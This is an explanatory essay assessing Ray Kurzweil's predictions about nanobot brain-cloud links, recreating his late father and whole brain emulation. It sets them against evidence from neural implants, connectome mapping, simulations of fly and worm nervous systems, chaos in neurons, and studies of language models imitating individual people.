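In Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), Kurzweil said that in the 2030s people would put computers the size of blood cells into their bloodstream. These would enter the brain and connect it to the cloud, meaning remote computers reached over the internet. *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us ‘Godlike’*, by Miles, adds that Kurzweil expects the devices to be tiny robots made from strands of DNA, moving through the brain's narrowest blood vessels. In *celebrating* (2020), a reissue of three of his older essays, Kurzweil writes that the devices could, for example, block the signals from a person's eyes and ears and substitute signals from a virtual world.

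The devices would then link the top layers of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, to an artificial neocortex in the cloud. Kurzweil thinks a person's neocortex has about 300 million modules that each learn to recognize a pattern, and that adding more would allow deeper thoughts. In Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, he compares this expansion to the growth of our ancestors' foreheads over the past two million years.

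Kurzweil expects the artificial part of a merged mind to eventually do most of the thinking, because computers keep improving and brains don't. He says this is basically what he means by the Singularity, according to WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*. He expects brains to be linked to the cloud in the 2030s, but Publishers Weekly's *The Singularity Is Nearer* gives a date of around 2045 for the interfaces that vastly expand the neocortex.

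| Step | What someone must measure | What someone must model | What someone must predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices in the brain | The activity of many neurons, for years, without harming them | How that activity relates to what the person perceives and intends | How the brain will react to the devices |
| Link to remote computers | Activity in the upper neocortex | A code that both the brain and the computers can use | Which signals the brain can learn to interpret |
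| Artificial part predominates | Whether memories and character stay the same | Enough of the person for the artificial part to carry on alone | How that person would think with far greater capacity |

The brain itself can do some of the modelling in the first two rows. Surgeons don't need a complete theory of hearing to give a deaf person hearing with a cochlear implant. The implant uses about 22 electrodes in place of the roughly 3,500 cells that send sound signals to the brain in a healthy inner ear. Speech often sounds robotic at first, but many users understand it well after months of practice.

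Learning doesn't solve the problem in the last row. Someone can use a phone every day for years without her childhood memories ending up in it, and she could use an artificial neocortex in the same way. When her biological brain died, those memories would be lost unless someone had copied them. So a merger meant to let people survive death still requires copying.

### Interfaces in 2026

Elon Musk's company Neuralink put its first implant into a person in January 2024. A surgical robot inserts threads with 1,024 electrodes into the part of the brain that controls movement, and a paralysed person can then move a computer cursor by intending to. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, says roughly a dozen people have Neuralink implants, although the company had counted 21 trial participants in January 2026.

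Other groups have restored speech. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, reported on a man with motor neurone disease whose speech was hard to understand. They placed 256 electrodes in the area of his brain that controls speech, and a computer turned his attempts to talk into text at about 32 words a minute, with 97.5 per cent of the words correct. The result is remarkable but far from a merger, because the system detects attempted movements of the mouth and throat and adds nothing to the man's thoughts.

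Companies that want to connect healthy people to computers are at an earlier stage. Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which announced about $250 million in funding in January 2026, much of it from OpenAI. It hopes to use molecules and ultrasound instead of inserting electrodes into brain tissue, but it had no product when it launched. In September Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, which wants people to inhale charged nanoparticles that a cap with magnetic coils would control. Oreskovic reports that the company has raised $27 million, is still experimenting on mice, and could show only a mock-up of the cap.

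Kurzweil has said that the merger would put nonbiological intelligence in "billions of different places in the brain". Going from 1,024 electrodes to a billion contacts would take 20 doublings. At one doubling a year, that would take until around 2046, close to his date for the Singularity. But in 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled only about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, 20 doublings would take 140 years. The comparison is rough, because newer methods have improved faster in animals and a useful link may need far fewer than a billion contacts, but it does show that Kurzweil needs something much better than steady improvement of today's implants.

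Kurzweil blames safety concerns for the delay in brain interfaces so far, and suggests that computers may soon simulate the brain well enough for engineers to develop interfaces without testing them on people. Becker's *Machines of Loving Grace* objects that Kurzweil hasn't explained how anyone could build such a simulation without first having the scanning technology it is supposed to help create. Partial simulations could still help with some design work, such as choosing where to put electrodes, but they couldn't replace tests of whether a device is still safe after ten years in a living brain.

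### Recreating a father

*When Humans & Machines Merge* (Kushner, 2009) describes Kurzweil's plan to bring back his father, Fredric, a musician from Vienna who died of a heart attack in 1970. Kurzweil has kept 50 boxes of his father's letters, music and bills, along with his doctoral thesis. An AI would send tiny robots to the grave to collect DNA, and send others into the brains of Kurzweil and anyone else who remembers Fredric, to read their memories. It would combine all this into a virtual figure or a robot that behaves as he did.

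Each source of information leaves out a great deal. DNA would help reconstruct Fredric's face and perhaps some of his temperament, but it contains no memories, and identical twins share their DNA without being the same person. Kurzweil's memories show Fredric only as his son saw him. An AI might infer what he was like with other people, but it would have to guess at anything he never told anyone or wrote down.

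The boxes probably contain the best evidence. If each holds 2,500 pages with 2,000 characters on a page, together they contain about 2 billion bits. Kurzweil's estimate for copying a person's mind is 10¹⁸ bits, 500 million times as much. Much of that information would be common to all human brains, so an AI wouldn't have to get it from the boxes, but nobody knows how much. Many different people could have left the same papers, and the AI would have to choose among those people.

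Kurzweil has already tried a modest version, a chatbot that draws on his father's writings. In PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*, he describes using it as "a little bit like talking to him". He expects the finished version to be extremely realistic. He concedes that it may not be the father he mourns, but in *Machines of Loving Grace* he also says that it could be "more like my father than my father would be, were he to live". That claim makes sense only if he means his father as he was in about 1970, since anyone would change over another fifty years. On that reading, the plan would produce a convincing memorial to his father, but his father would not have survived.

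### Scan, translate, run

A preserved brain would contain far more information than boxes of papers. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Bostrom describe how someone might copy such a brain.

1. **Scan.** Technicians preserve the brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain.
2. **Translate.** Software traces every neuron through the slices, finds the synapses, where one neuron passes signals to another, and estimates how strong each one is. It then turns all this into equations.
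3. **Run.** A computer solves the equations, together with a simulated body and surroundings, since a brain with no senses would not behave normally.

Modellers could copy a mind without understanding how the brain thinks. If they have the right rules for the brain's small parts and a complete record of how those parts connect, thought should follow. This also requires that there be some level of detail below which differences don't matter. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates show that the resources needed depend enormously on where that level is.

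| Smallest thing in the model | Calculations per second |
|---|---|
| Whole neurons that fire or don't fire | 10¹⁸ |
| The electrical behaviour of each part of a neuron | 10²² |
| The amounts of different chemicals in each part | 10²⁵ |
| The amounts of different proteins as well | 10²⁶ |
| Single molecules moving at random | 10⁴³ |

The fastest supercomputers already have the computing power for the table's first row. If computers doubled in speed every year, they would take another 27 years to reach the row for proteins and 83 years to reach the row for single molecules. Kurzweil's highest estimate, 10¹⁹, is near the top of the table. He and the neurobiologist Michael Hendricks disagree about how much detail an emulation needs, and neither has measured it. In a passage The New Republic quotes, Kurzweil says "we needn't worry" if an emulation leaves out a certain protein. Hendricks told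 Becker that synapses and neurons differ from one another in many ways, and that the information needed is probably beyond all the computing our society will do for decades.

### Wiring maps and what they leave out

Scanning has advanced a long way, though only in small brains and small pieces of large ones.

| Tissue | Year | Cells | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole nervous system of a worm | 1986 | 302 neurons | about 7,000 |
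| Whole brain of an adult fruit fly | 2024 | 139,255 neurons | over 50 million |
| A cubic millimetre of human cortex | 2024 | 57,000 cells | about 150 million |
| A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | 2025 | over 200,000 cells | 523 million |

The piece of mouse cortex is about a five-hundredth of the animal's brain. The images of the human piece take up 1.4 million gigabytes, and a whole human brain is more than a million times larger than that piece. All these maps come from dead tissue. In 2005 Kurzweil predicted that during the 2020s people would observe every relevant feature of a working brain from inside it, at very high resolution. Nobody is close to doing this.

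Translation has had one striking success, a 2024 computer model of nearly the whole fly brain by Philip Shiu and colleagues. They gave every neuron the same simple electrical properties and took only its connections and likely type of signal from the wiring map. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons make a fly start to feed. A wiring map evidently contains a lot of information about behaviour, even with most of the biology left out. But feeding is a reflex that all flies share, and the model doesn't learn or show what the fly whose brain was mapped had experienced.

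Results from the worm are more discouraging. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated its neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The wiring map predicted the responses poorly, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapses with. Nearly forty years after the map appeared, scientists still lacked basic information about how signals travel through the worm's 302 neurons, and copying a person would require that kind of information for 86 billion.

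A large brain simulation is not necessarily a copy of any individual's brain. In 2025 researchers in Japan and the United States used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate an entire mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. They built the model from measurements of many animals, so it represents a typical mouse. To recreate one particular mouse, they would have needed that animal's wiring and synapse strengths.

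### Chaos in the brain

Heninger and Johnson doubt that brain modellers can safely ignore detail below any particular level. If a neuron is chaotic, tiny differences inside it can change when it fires. A model that treats the neuron as a simple unit with a few variables might still reproduce its typical behaviour, but not if that behaviour itself changes unpredictably or depends on the neuron's exact starting state. Modellers would then have to represent proteins, and if a protein amplified even smaller differences, they might need quantum calculations for individual atoms. Heninger and Johnson conclude that chaos makes emulation on an ordinary computer "wildly more difficult – or perhaps even impossible".

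Experiments can test this objection, which is more specific than Landgrebe and Smith's claim that nobody can model a system as complex as a brain. Scientists have found chaos in individual neurons, small networks and the sense organs of living animals, but Heninger and Johnson note that each of these can also behave non-chaotically. For example, when Japanese researchers stimulated a squid's giant nerve fibre with a rhythmic current in the 1980s, it fired regularly at some rhythms and chaotically at others.

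How reliably a neuron fires can also depend on its input. In 1995 Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly gave neurons from a rat's cortex the same input. With a constant current, the neurons fired at different times on each trial. With a fluctuating current, more like what they receive in a living brain, many of their signals came at the same time on every trial, to within about a millisecond. A simple model of these neurons might work well for one kind of input and badly for another.

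Networks of neurons can amplify very small changes. Michael London and colleagues estimated in 2010 that one extra signal from a neuron in a rat's cortex causes about 28 extra signals among the neurons it connects to. Without damping, this would lead to over 17 million extra signals after five rounds. Brains do damp the effect, because otherwise every stray signal would cause a seizure, but the exact pattern of firing still soon changes.

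London and colleagues drew a conclusion from this result that helps the defenders of emulation, even though the result itself seems to support the objection. If one stray signal disturbs the exact pattern so easily, the cortex probably can't rely on that pattern to store or process much information, and would have to use something sturdier, such as how often groups of neurons fire. A model that got these average rates right could ignore much of the detail. Their argument is indirect, and some brain systems do depend on precise timing, such as those that locate a sound by comparing when it reaches each ear.

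Nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic, or whether differences between atoms grow enough to affect behaviour rather than dying out at some scale in between. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, and plausible that people need this amplification of small differences for some of their abilities. If people only need it as a source of randomness, a computer could supply random numbers instead.

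### Exact prediction and likeness

Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that an emulation would gradually diverge from the original, but thought it could still succeed if it did things the original might well have done. Even a perfect atom-for-atom copy would soon act differently from the original because random events in the two brains would differ, so it would be unreasonable to demand a closer match from a computer model.

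Chaos limits how well anyone can predict a person's behaviour, but a copy could still be a good likeness if the person's habits are stable and the modellers can find them. Suppose that a woman orders coffee on 70 per cent of mornings and tea on the rest, with no pattern that anyone can find. The best prediction is coffee every day, which is right 70 per cent of the time, but a copy that always ordered coffee would be a poor likeness because she likes tea too. A copy that chose at random each morning, with a 70 per cent chance of coffee, would be an excellent likeness, though its order would match hers on only 58 per cent of mornings (0.7² + 0.3²).

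The objection from chaos still has some force. If a small error could put the copied brain into a different lasting state, such as a severe depression, the copy's habits would be wrong too. Its memories also have to be right in detail. If it remembered a plausible wedding instead of the one the original person had, the copy would be a failure, even if it behaved in ways typical of that person.

Memories don't seem to depend on the brain's exact activity at any moment. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until almost all electrical activity in the brain stops, and the patients usually still have their memories when they wake. Lasting memories must therefore be stored in something stable, where a scan might find them. These cases don't show whether a map of the brain's wiring is enough or whether the scan must also record the state of the proteins at each synapse.

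Kurzweil's promise of survival requires a very good likeness with the right memories, but not exact prediction. In an essay in *celebrating*, he imagines a copy that could pass a "Ray Kurzweil" Turing test, so that nobody could tell it from him. But he denies that the copy would be him, because someone could make it while he slept and he would never know. If that person then destroyed the original, he would be dead. He adds that replacing his brain bit by bit would end with the same result, so it should also mean his death. However, he notes that the body constantly replaces its own molecules and people don't think they die of it, and he leaves the puzzle unsolved.

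In Scientific American, Chalmers offers what he calls the Buddhist view, that each waking is a bit like the start of a new person and ordinary survival is no more than this. If so, a good enough reconstruction would also count as survival. Someone who rejects this view could accept every technical claim about copying and still refuse the procedure. The copy would also have to be conscious, and Kurzweil admits that no one can test for that scientifically. He predicts only that people will come to believe such copies are conscious.

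### Imitating particular people

Language models can already imitate a person to some degree without any information about the person's brain. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer questions as that person would. The participants took the same survey of attitudes and behaviour twice, two weeks apart, so the researchers could also measure how consistent people's own answers were.

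People gave the same answer both times to about 81 per cent of the questions, and the models matched people's first answers on about 69 per cent. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a score of 0.85, where 1 would mean that a model predicted a person's answers as well as that person's own later answers did. Models given only basic facts such as age, sex, race and political views scored 0.71. So the interviews helped, but most of the score could be reached using facts that many other people share. In games where people divided or risked money, models given the interviews scored only 0.66.

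A harder test in 2025 gave worse results. Tianyi Peng and colleagues built models of people from their answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then compared the models with the same people in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a model's answers and the person's was about 0.2, so the models accounted for roughly 4 per cent of the differences between people. The models' answers also varied less than real people's. The models did much worse in new situations than on familiar survey questions, and a copy that lived for centuries would constantly meet new situations.

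A chatbot given 50 boxes of Fredric Kurzweil's papers might therefore guess many of his opinions correctly, especially those he shared with other musicians of his generation. Researchers can check a model of a living person by asking that person the same questions, but Fredric is dead, and his son, who would judge the chatbot's answers, is also one of its main sources.
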